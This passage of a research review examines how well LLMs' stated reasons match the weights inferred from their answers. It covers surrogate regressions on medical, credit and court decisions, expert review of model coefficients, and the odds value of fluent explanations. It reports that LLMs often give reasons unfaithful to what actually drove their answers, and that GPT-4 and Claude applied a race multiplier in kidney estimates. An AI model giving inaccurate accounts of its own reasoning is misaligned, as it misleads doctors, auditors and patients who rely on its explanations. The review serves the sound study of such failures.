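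The researchers take this as support for the surrogate, reasoning that poor predictions would suggest the approximation had failed. But a regression could describe an LLM perfectly and still predict badly if the LLM had poor medical knowledge. Only the R² measures how well the regression describes GPT-4. The Biobank result is evidence that GPT-4's weights make medical sense.

### Race and kidney function

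The same study found something about estimates of kidney function that would be hard to see in written reasons. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A 2009 equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Scientists have since rejected this adjustment, and the 2021 version leaves it out.

Han and colleagues asked the three LLMs to estimate kidney function for 20,000 invented patients, each described as Black or White. The standard equation multiplies its terms, so the researchers took logarithms, fitted a linear regression and converted the coefficients back into multipliers. The multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4's multiplier nearly matched the old race adjustment, and Claude's was larger.

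Suppose a White patient's estimate is 55. Values that stay below 60 usually indicate chronic kidney disease. GPT-4 would give an otherwise identical Black patient about 63 and Claude would give about 67, so that patient might not be diagnosed. Gemini would still give 55.

A written explanation for one of these patients might have mentioned race, but probably not how much it changed the estimate. Comparing one Black patient with one White patient wouldn't have established the size of the effect either, because answers vary even for the same patient. In an example from the study, three answers about the same 58-year-old woman were 81.53, 85.35 and 81.27. With 20,000 patients, most of this noise averages out, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's multiplier is narrow, from 1.149 to 1.158.

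An earlier study asked LLMs how to estimate kidney function, and they often gave the outdated equations. This shows that the models could reproduce the adjustment, but it doesn't show how strongly the adjustment affected their own estimates. Han and colleagues tested three LLMs from 2023 and 2024, so the multipliers may not hold for current models.

### The attribute a model names

Han and colleagues asked only for numbers, so they had no stated weights to compare with the inferred ones. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, collected both. They had LLMs choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described as low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how reliably patients take the drug). Neither option was ever better on all four. The LLM also had to name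 the attribute that mattered most.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices, using the difference between the two options on each attribute. Suppose the coefficients are 1.2 per step of efficacy and 0.9 per step of safety. If drug A is one step better on efficacy and drug B is two steps better on safety, efficacy adds 1.2 in favour of A and safety adds 1.8 in favour of B. The regression predicts B because safety contributes more to this choice, even though efficacy has the larger coefficient.

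Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 14B, each in a thinking and a non-thinking mode. On new problems, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that gave all four attributes equal weight.

There was little room to do better, because the LLMs weren't consistent. When the researchers repeated a problem, sometimes with the options or attributes in a different order, two answers agreed only 73% of the time. At that rate, no rule that ignores the order could match more than about 86% of the answers.

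The attribute the LLM named was the regression's main driver in 61.0% of cases. Picking one of the four attributes at random would match the main driver 25% of the time, and picking only among those that favour the chosen option would match it more often. The regression's accuracy and this match rate sometimes differed widely. On the software problems, the regression predicted 86.5% of the choices of GPT-5 nano in non-thinking mode, but the attribute the model named was the main driver only 36.8% of the time.

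Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed nearly equal amounts. In the quarter of cases where the two contributions were closest, the LLM named a different attribute from the regression 42% of the time. This fell to 11% where the contributions were furthest apart.

A mismatch could also mean that the regression is wrong. To check, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time in 314 cases where the LLM and the regression disagreed. Removing the attribute that the regression identified as the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one that the LLM had named changed it in 36.0%. The LLMs were inconsistent, so some choices would have changed anyway, but the gap is good evidence that the regression was usually the better guide.

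### Training models to report their weights

A model's answer that efficacy is a drug's most important attribute may only reflect common sense. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that common sense couldn't predict.

They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. To test what the models had learned, they used regression to infer the weights from new choices. The inferred weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, which suggests the models had learned the preferences fairly well.

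In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the inferred weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains very little of the match. But even 0.54 is modest, because it means the stated weights account for only about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in the inferred ones.

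Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports of the weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which correspond to about 55% of the variation. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people is about 0.80.

The training also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result matters more in practice, since a bank or a hospital wants to know the weights its LLM already has. But common sense can again help, because a model may use the same ideas about Valjean to make the choice and to describe it.

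The researchers don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to describe itself that way. They also tested only two models from 2024, on one kind of choice. Even so, the results suggest that developers could improve the poor match between stated and inferred weights through training. They would need inferred weights to check whether the training had worked.

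### Court rulings and credit ratings

An organisation may also want to know whether an LLM weighs the facts of a case as its own staff do. Weller and Barkett fitted one regression to an institution's past decisions and another to an LLM's decisions on the same cases. They compared the two sets of weights using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. For example, the cosine similarity of the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) is (2×1 + 1×2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8.

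The first institution the researchers studied was the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 rulings on the right to a fair trial and described each case by 45 yes-or-no features, on matters such as delays and access to a lawyer. Across ten LLMs, the similarity between the model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4 mini. Models with weights closer to the court's agreed with its rulings more often. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised the similarity by 0.91 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but barely changed it for models that were already close to the court.

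The second test used the ratings of consumer borrowers in a well-known German dataset. The researchers chose 600 applicants, half rated as good risks and half as bad, and gave five LLMs the dataset's 20 features for each applicant. The AUROC in the table measures how well a regression on those features predicted each LLM's own decisions.

| LLM | AUROC for predicting its decisions | Agreement with the real ratings | Applicants it called good risks |
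|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.907 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.930 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.944 | 44.2% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.939 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.930 | 52.5% | 5.5% |

The LLMs followed fairly regular rules, but these had almost nothing to do with the real ratings. The LLMs agreed with about 50% of the ratings, as guessing would have. A surrogate can therefore fit an LLM closely even when the LLM decides badly. A regression fitted to the real ratings agreed with 71.5% of them. Its AUROC was only 0.776, so the lender's decisions were harder to predict than the LLMs', possibly because the LLMs had only the 20 features to use, while the lender's staff may have known other things about the applicants.

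Weller and Barkett also looked at features that discrimination law protects. When they described the lender's weights in the prompt, the LLMs' weights moved towards some of them. For example, the average share of weight on the state of the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But the weight on being a foreign worker fell in four of the five models, from 0.15 to 0.03 for Claude, although the lender's weight was 0.13. The study can't show whether the models resisted a discriminatory rule or are simply bad at adopting a rule that someone gives them.

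By contrast, Claude's stated weights labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. An auditor who read only the stated weights would probably have overestimated the model's bias, whereas people usually worry that an LLM will hide its bias.

### Feature rankings on tabular data

Two 2025 studies compared the feature importance that LLMs state with the importance inferred from their answers, without fitting a surrogate regression. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (Li, Xu and Li, 2025) asked nine LLMs to rank the features in 15 datasets by importance. The study then removed one feature at a time from every record and ranked the features by how much the LLM's accuracy fell.

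The two rankings often had little in common. On census data about income, the correlations between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.55, and none was statistically significant. On a diabetes dataset, GPT-4.1 mini's stated ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly each feature was related to diabetes in the data, but −0.10 with the effect of removing each feature. It seems to have described what predicts diabetes rather than what determined its own answers. One exception was a small DeepSeek model, whose two rankings had a correlation of 0.95 on the same dataset.

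The removal test is a weaker measure of importance than a regression on the LLM's answers. If removing a feature turns 50 wrong answers right and 50 right answers wrong, accuracy stays the same and the feature looks unimportant. If two features carry similar information, removing either one may make little difference. On the income data, removing features barely changed GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy, so its ranking mostly ordered features that were nearly tied. Li and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the two rankings differ, but less evidence that the LLMs' statements are wrong.

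AlMarri and colleagues used SHAP to estimate how much each feature affected three LLMs' loan predictions. All three models answered that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. The SHAP estimates matched this for Llama and Qwen, but suggested that high ratios raised Gemma's estimate of the chance of repayment. If that is right, a rejected applicant who acted on Gemma's answer and paid off some debt could get a worse score. But the SHAP estimate is rough, because it comes from 250 loans and only a few sampled feature combinations for each.

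SHAP can also show that a model hardly uses a feature. The loan's term, three or five years, was the third most important feature for LightGBM, with an average contribution of 0.023. For the three LLMs, its average contribution was between 0.000 and 0.008. An LLM's list of reasons for its answer is unlikely to include the facts it hardly used.

### When inferred weights mislead

Inferred weights depend on the cases the researcher invents. In the heart study, each medical condition was present in half the patients, and the conditions were independent, so a quarter of patients had both atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease. In the UK Biobank, only about 1% of people have either one. The regression therefore describes the LLMs' risk estimates better for very sick patients than for ordinary ones. For a 45-year-old woman with no illnesses, a blood pressure of 120/80 and normal blood tests,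 GPT-4's coefficients add up to a risk of about −7%, which is impossible.

The weights also depend on what else the prompt contains. With all 20 risk factors, being male added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-4's answers. When Han and colleagues gave it only the factors in the American equations, being male added 13.5 points. The weight for smoking rose from 5.4 to 9.0, while the weight for diabetes fell from 14.6 to 10.8. The features had been drawn independently, so leaving some out of the regression but not the prompt would hardly have changed the other coefficients. GPT-4 must therefore have answered differently when it had fewer facts. An LLM may also answer differently when it has to write its reasons first, so weights from a prompt that asks for only a number may not apply to one that asks for an explanation.

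The differences between the three race multipliers suggest that each new version of a model needs new estimates. GPT-4 took about a second to answer, so collecting 200,000 answers one at a time would take more than two days.

An additive regression also misses interactions. In another experiment, Han and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate lung capacity and fitted separate regressions for men and women. GPT-4's estimates were 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for White men, but 0.162 litres lower for Black women than for White women. A single regression without a product term for race and sex would have given a difference of about 0.09 litres for everyone, which is too large for men and too small for women.

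Researchers can look for such cases in the regression's errors, as Rahul and colleagues did. Freedman and Toni instead tried a surrogate that could give each combination of differences its own prediction, and it matched 80.6% of choices, up from 80.4%. This suggests that interactions mattered little, but the test was weak because it had fewer than two training problems per possible combination.

The loss can be small for conventional models too. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned the explanations of four black-box models into additive predictors. The best of these scored 0.895, while the models themselves averaged 0.917. The paper attributes the gap to interactions. But an average over many cases can hide a large error for a few people, as the lung example shows.

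The regression also can't detect the influence of a feature that the researcher left out. If an LLM reads applicants' names but the regression includes only income and debt, the LLM may look unbiased when it isn't. Han and colleagues therefore treat the method as a way to flag possible problems, and warn that finding none doesn't mean there are none.

Surrogates fit LLMs well in some studies and badly in others. The table includes the closest match that Garnelo and Czarnecki found for Claude Opus 4.6.

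| Study | What the LLM received | How well the simpler model matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, heart risk | 20 named features, invented patients | R² of 0.68 to 0.88 |
| Han and colleagues, kidney function | 4 named features, invented patients | R² of 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Freedman and Toni | 4 named attributes, invented options | 80.4% of choices |
| Weller and Barkett, credit | 20 named features, real applicants | AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94 |
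| Garnelo and Czarnecki | numbered columns and labelled examples, real data | 64.8% of predictions |

These measures aren't directly comparable, but an AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to roughly 85% agreement if the decisions are evenly split and the scores follow a bell curve.

Claude may have been hard to match because its columns had no names. An LLM that reads "diabetes" can apply a general idea that it raises the risk, and ideas of this kind often add up in a fairly simple way. Claude had to work out a rule from examples in the prompt, which it did badly, and a failed attempt to find a pattern may not resemble any simple model. The use of real data seems a less likely reason, because the credit applicants were real too and the regressions fitted those decisions well. The comparison also differed, since Garnelo and Czarnecki looked for a familiar method that behaved like Claude, while the other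 studies estimated weights from the LLM's own answers.

A hospital that uses an LLM on named features could therefore reasonably hope that a regression would fit the LLM's answers well, but it would have to check before relying on the weights. It could set aside some of its own patients' records, compare the regression's predictions with the LLM's answers for them, and look at the largest errors.

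## How domain experts check coefficients and written reasons

A statistician can show that a regression fits an LLM's answers closely, but usually only a doctor will notice that one of the weights makes no medical sense. The same is true of regressions fitted to real outcomes, which experts were checking long before LLMs existed. Experts can also read an LLM's written reasons, but this tests something different.

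### Reading a table of coefficients

The expert compares the sign and size of each coefficient in the table with what is known about the feature. Writing down the expected signs first helps, because people can think of a reason for almost any coefficient once they have seen it.

If a coefficient is surprising, the next step is to find out why. Someone may have swapped the codes for "yes" and "no", or entered missing values as zero. The feature may overlap with others in the model, which probably explains PREDICT's tiny coefficient for moderate obesity. Or the coefficient may describe a real pattern that would be harmful to rely on in the model's intended use. Depending on the cause, the team can keep the term, correct the data and refit, delete the term, or constrain it, for example by preventing the predicted risk from falling with age.

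### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of such a check, from a large research project in the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

Neural networks predicted pneumonia deaths best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers also tried a method that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The rule makes no medical sense, but it matched the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients.

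A model with this rule would be dangerous if hospitals used it to decide whom to admit. It would rate people with asthma as low-risk and recommend treating them at home, without the care that had kept earlier patients with asthma alive.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get intensive treatment, for example, and a network could then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by setting one coefficient to zero or a positive number. They chose readable models, even though these were less accurate.

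Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted an additive model with curves and a few pairs of features, the same type as an EBM. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The new model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and its graphs showed several other oddities.

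| Term | What the model learned | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Lower risk | Patients went straight to intensive care |
| Chronic lung disease | Lower risk | Perhaps earlier and more intensive care |
| History of chest pain | Lower risk | Perhaps earlier and more intensive care |
| Heart rate | No difference between 40 and 120 | The data recorded normal rates as 0, so there were no values in this range |
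| Age | Risk falls after 100 | Very few patients were that old |

The original project had missed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-learning method had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers didn't know that the data contained more problems like the one with asthma. But they also had a logistic regression, and if its coefficient for chest pain was negative, it showed the problem in the 1990s and nobody acted on it. A readable model makes such a discovery possible, but someone still has to check every coefficient and notice the one that looks wrong.

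### Correcting a term

Deleting a term from an additive model leaves the other terms unchanged. Caruana and colleagues also shift each term to average zero across the patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average score. For example, if asthma has a coefficient of −0.5 and 10% of patients have it, the shifted term adds −0.45 for those patients and +0.05 for everyone else.

The effect of removing the asthma column and refitting the model is less predictable. The pneumonia data also include wheezing, which is common in people with asthma, so the refitted model might give wheezing some of the misleading weight.

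Choosing a corrected coefficient is harder. The records don't show how many asthma patients would have died at home, so the new value has to come from medical judgement. The corrected model will probably also score worse on the old data, because the asthma patients in those data did die less often. A team that judged models only by their test scores would probably reject the correction.

Whether a term needs correcting depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the uncorrected pneumonia model good for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare with the care they normally get, but thinks it needs correcting before doctors use it to choose treatments. Caruana also corrects the age curve so that risk never falls as age increases, and warns that jumps at round numbers nearly always come from human decisions or policies.

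### Whether doctors agree on what to remove

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues tested this kind of review with twelve doctors at a German university hospital. The model predicted deaths in intensive care and was of the same type as the 2015 pneumonia model. After a ten-minute training video, each doctor examined graphs of eight of the model's terms, four chosen because they agreed with medical knowledge and four because they contradicted it.

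The doctors understood the graphs fairly well. They correctly answered 83% of yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the risk was lowest at a breathing rate of about 20. Guessing would have scored 50%. Their median confidence was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels.

But the doctors didn't agree on which terms to keep. The researchers measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.01 across the eight terms, four of which were sound. Some doctors kept most terms and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge.

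The doctors' low agreement seriously weakens the case for expert review, because two hospitals could start with the same model and end up with different ones. However, the doctors worked alone and had no instructions about how strict to be, so Hegselmann and colleagues had expected this. A panel that discussed each term and knew the model's purpose might agree more. The doctors' disagreement was also about the model's actual terms, so more data could settle it.

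### Rating written reasons

To check an LLM's reasons, researchers usually give experts the record, the model's answer and its explanation for a sample of cases, and ask them to rate each explanation. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, for example, clinicians assessed whether explanations were correct and complete. Under other protocols, experts judge whether an explanation is useful or easy to follow.

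Shao and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for scoring explanations from their Reflective Cognitive Architecture (RCA), the system in which LLMs write and revise their own prediction rules. To score 7 or more out of 10 for balance, an explanation has to cover the main factors for and against the prediction and briefly say why the opposing ones don't change the conclusion. An explanation that lists only supporting factors gets 3 at most. Adjacent score ranges share an end point, so a 7 for medical soundness can mean that an explanation agrees with medical knowledge either "fully" or "mostly".

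One explanation supported the conclusion that a 74-year-old cancer patient was likely to develop a blood clot from a catheter. The patient had a normal level of D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, but according to the explanation, a normal result may not rule out a clot in someone with cancer. The explanation scored 7 for clarity, 6 for logic, 7 for medical soundness and 5 for balance, partly because it included signs of low risk without analysing them properly. Another explanation, about a 46-year-old, weighed both sides and scored 9 or 10 on every scale.

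These ratings are informative about the medicine and the writing, but they don't depend on how the model reached its prediction. Suppose two models predict a clot, one because of the patient's D-dimer and the other because of age, and both write the same paragraph crediting the D-dimer. A rater would have no reason to score the paragraphs differently, although only the first model's is faithful. More raters or a better scale wouldn't help, because raters see the same output from both models.

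An LLM trained on the pneumonia records could learn to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthma might still appear as a cause for concern in its explanations, because it does in medical texts. A doctor would rate that statement as correct and miss the dangerous pattern. To find it, someone would have to estimate asthma's weight from the LLM's answers to many varied records.

### High ratings for wrong predictions

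Qwen3-235B's explanations of its catheter clot predictions scored well, although most of the predictions were wrong. The table shows the kinds of mistakes that it and two other systems made on the 63 test patients. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that only four of these patients had a clot.

| Model | Correct predictions | Clots found | False alarms | Logic score | Medical soundness score |
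|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 13 of 63 | 4 of 4 | 50 | 8.81 | 8.71 |
| CatBoost, explained by Qwen3-235B | 47 of 63 | 2 of 4 | 14 | 8.13 | 7.31 |
| RCA with GPT-4.1 | 55 of 63 | 1 of 4 | 5 | 8.59 | 8.87 |

Qwen3-235B wrote explanations for its own predictions and for those of CatBoost, a decision-tree model. The explanations for CatBoost's predictions scored lower, even though CatBoost was right far more often. One possible reason is that an LLM can more easily justify a prediction it made itself. Qwen3-235B gave false alarms for 50 patients, and it probably had real risk factors to cite each time, since these were cancer patients with catheters.

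RCA's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that always predicted "no clot" would have been correct for 59 of the 63 patients.

In a separate comparison, three clinicians saw explanations from RCA and Qwen3-235B side by side for 50 cases from each of three datasets, and chose the better one on each of the four criteria. This method avoids vague rating scales, but it measures which explanation clinicians prefer and doesn't test faithfulness.

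### One review or thousands

Hegselmann and colleagues prefer readable models partly because doctors often don't have time to check an explanation for each patient. With a readable model, experts can check the terms once and then use the predictions without checking each one.

Experts can often check a regression's coefficients in far less time than they would need to check written explanations. Suppose a hospital makes 10,000 predictions a year. If an expert spends ten minutes on each of 20 coefficients, the review takes a little over three hours. Reading 10,000 written explanations at three minutes each would take 500 hours. The hospital would have to review the coefficients again whenever it refitted the regression, but even monthly reviews would take only about 40 hours a year.

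This advantage depends on the table being short. The model the German doctors reviewed had 34 features and 68 terms. A version with 714 features had a better AUROC (0.872 versus 0.850), but it could include about 250,000 pairs of features, too many for anyone to check. Reviewing terms one at a time also works badly when features overlap. The intensive-care model included both a patient's total score on a consciousness scale and the separate scores that make up the total, so an expert would have to interpret them all together.

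A hospital is unlikely to read all 10,000 explanations, so it would probably check a random sample. Suppose experts read 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If experts read a random sample of 300 explanations and find no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%, or 100 faulty explanations a year if the model writes 10,000. For a sample with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the sample size. To lower this limit to 0.1%, the experts would have to read about 3,000 explanations without finding an error.

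The calculation assumes that the experts notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The limit also applies only to the average error rate across all patients. If 3% of the patients are pregnant, a sample of 300 will contain about nine pregnant women, and finding no errors in nine explanations is compatible with an error rate of up to 28% in that group. The hospital could sample more cases from small groups, but it would first have to think of which groups might be a problem. A regression with a pregnancy term shows that term's weight in one row, however rare pregnancy is among the patients.

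The 1% limit applies only to errors that an expert can see in the text. Reading more explanations lowers this limit but does not show how many of them are unfaithful.

### Comparing an LLM's reasons with another model's

Expert time is expensive, so some researchers compare an LLM's reasons with the features that matter most to a conventional model.

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died in hospital. The LLM was given 18 facts about each patient and estimated the risk of death under four different prompts. An XGBoost model trained on 1,016 other patients ranked the patients by risk more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.861 to 0.874 for the LLM.

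Kuo and colleagues also asked the LLM to rank the 18 features by importance and compared its rankings with XGBoost's SHAP values, but no clinicians rated the reasons. The correlations ranged from 0.319 to 0.474, depending on the prompt, and only the highest was statistically significant (p = 0.049). With 18 features, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so we can't tell from this study whether the match is weak or moderate. The researchers asked for each ranking only once, so they couldn't measure how much the LLM's rankings vary from run to run.

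The LLM consistently ranked the patient's best movement response, part of a standard test of consciousness, among the more important features, but XGBoost ranked it near the bottom. The LLM's ranking could still be accurate, both for its own predictions and medically. XGBoost may have got much of the same information from the eye-opening and speech scores and the muscle power of the limbs, which were also in the data.

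Ni, Yin and colleagues made a similar comparison, described by Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They used records and pharmacy surveys from 2,364 cancer patients to predict who would stop taking their at-home cancer medication earlier than planned. After extra training on the task, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 87%, compared with 83% for the best of four conventional models.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to explain individual predictions and converted its explanations into importance scores, a method they call *mimic-SHAP*. Body mass index and age ranked as the most important features for both models. Among the less important features, GPT-4o's explanations gave more weight to patients' earlier illnesses, while the conventional model gave more weight to drugs and procedures.

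Mimic-SHAP scores come from what the LLM writes, so they are a kind of stated weight. Despite their name, they measure something different from SHAP.

In both studies, the SHAP values describe the conventional model, not the LLM. Suppose XGBoost relies most on blood-pressure support, then on the pupils, then on movement, while an LLM uses the same features in the opposite order. If the LLM reports its own order accurately, its ranking will have a correlation of −1 with XGBoost's. If it reports XGBoost's order, perhaps because medical texts emphasise the same features, the correlation will be +1 even though the report is false. The comparison can therefore score an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one.

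Agreement with a good predictive model is some evidence that an LLM's reasons make sense for the patients in the data. To test whether those reasons are faithful to how the LLM made its prediction, researchers need to change the records and see how its answers change. Kuo and colleagues are careful to describe SHAP values and an LLM's rankings as different kinds of things.

Their study also found that the LLM predicted death for many patients who survived. With a 50% cut-off, it did so for about 154 of the 349 survivors when its prompt contained no example patients, and for about 216 when the prompt included examples, all of them patients who had died. A doctor would find this difficult to spot by reading a few explanations, because every survivor was seriously ill and each explanation might give good reasons for concern. The excess becomes obvious only when someone counts the predicted deaths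 and compares them with what happened.

### What an expert can learn from written reasons

Written reasons have an advantage when a doctor is looking at a single patient. Suppose someone enters a woman's systolic blood pressure as 153 instead of 135. If she is of average age and takes no blood pressure drugs, PREDICT's coefficient of 0.0137 per mm Hg adds about 0.25 to her score, which raises the predicted rate of events by 28%. The coefficient table is still correct, so an expert who reviews it won't find the error. But if an LLM writes that the patient's blood pressure of 153 is a concern, a doctor who has just measured it will notice the mistake.

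Doctors can also notice when an explanation leaves out an important fact. If an LLM reads a patient's notes and recommends a drug without mentioning a recorded allergy to it, the doctor knows to check the recommendation. A regression can't use the allergy unless the analyst included it as a feature, and a doctor who sees only the final risk may not remember which facts the model used.

Some of this advantage comes from explaining an individual patient's prediction, which an additive model can also do. In their second study, Caruana and colleagues used a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could review all the terms, but the researchers sorted them by how much each contributed to a given patient's score. For one high-risk patient, the top six terms were all drugs, mostly for chemotherapy or its side effects. A doctor could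 infer that the patient had cancer that might not be responding to treatment.

Those six terms added 1.54 to the patient's score, which multiplies the odds of returning to hospital by about 4.7. Caruana and colleagues incorrectly give the factor as 3.

An LLM's explanation includes no such calculation, so the doctor has to check each statement against the record and medical knowledge, which doesn't always reveal a mistake. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly predicted a clot and described a D-dimer level of 0.84 mg/L as a sign of high risk. In that hospital's data, the risk rose only above about 1.5 mg/L. But laboratories commonly treat anything above 0.5 mg/L as raised, so a doctor who didn't know the local data could reasonably have accepted the explanation.

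A doctor who finds a mistake in the reasons has grounds to check the record and reconsider the prediction, even if the reasons are unfaithful. Finding no mistake is much weaker evidence about the prediction, because the model may have described the patient accurately but based its answer on something else.

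## When a fluent explanation is taken as evidence

An explanation is evidence that a prediction is right only if it is more likely to accompany a right prediction than a wrong one. A doctor who finds nothing wrong with a sensible explanation will probably trust the prediction more, but how much more they should trust it depends on how often the model writes equally sensible explanations for wrong predictions.

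Suppose that 80% of a model's predictions are right, and that readers find its reasons convincing for 95% of the right predictions and 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, readers would find the reasons convincing for 760 of the 800 right ones and 180 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 940 predictions with convincing reasons, 760 are right, or 80.9%. Convincing reasons should therefore raise a reader's confidence in a prediction by less than one percentage point.

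The general rule uses odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of right predictions with convincing reasons / share of wrong predictions with convincing reasons)

If 95% of right predictions and 90% of wrong ones sound convincing, a convincing explanation raises the odds that the prediction is right from 4 to 4 × 0.95/0.90, or 4.22. Statisticians call the fraction 0.95/0.90 the *likelihood ratio*. If a developer improves the model's prose until 99% of both right and wrong predictions sound convincing, the ratio falls to 1 and the explanation is no longer evidence that the prediction is right.

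The table keeps the model's accuracy at 80% and changes only how often its wrong predictions sound convincing.

| Right predictions that sound convincing | Wrong predictions that sound convincing | Confidence after convincing reasons | Confidence after unconvincing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 80.9% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 50% | 88.4% | 28.6% |
| 95% | 10% | 97.4% | 18.2% |

These percentages depend on the reader as well as the model. The second row applies to a specialist who detects half of the bad explanations, while the first may apply to a patient who reads the same explanations.

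Some flaws in an explanation are more informative than a general impression of it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 3 of 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. If 2% of explanations for right answers did too, a reader who was 80% confident that an answer was right should drop to 24% after finding a contradiction. Finding none should raise the 80% only to 84%, because most explanations for wrong answers had no contradictions either.

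The same table of coefficients accompanies every prediction, so the table has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. But a regression also gives a probability, and if the model is well calibrated, the reader can already judge from that probability how confident to be.

### Lay people and doctors diagnosing skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how explanations affect people's decisions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of moles and judged whether each was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They made each judgement with and without advice from an image-recognition model, which was right on 10 of the 12.

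Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, some saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and some saw a written explanation from GPT-4V. The researchers had given GPT-4V the other model's prediction, right or wrong, and asked it to explain why that was the diagnosis.

The table shows how the advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

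| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest fall. In every row, the fall is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. The more persuasive formats seem to have pushed people harder towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. If explanations had helped people tell right advice from wrong, the gain should have grown without a matching growth in the fall. The size of the difference between formats is uncertain, though. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimated that the fall was 4.8 points larger with written explanations than with the prediction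 alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

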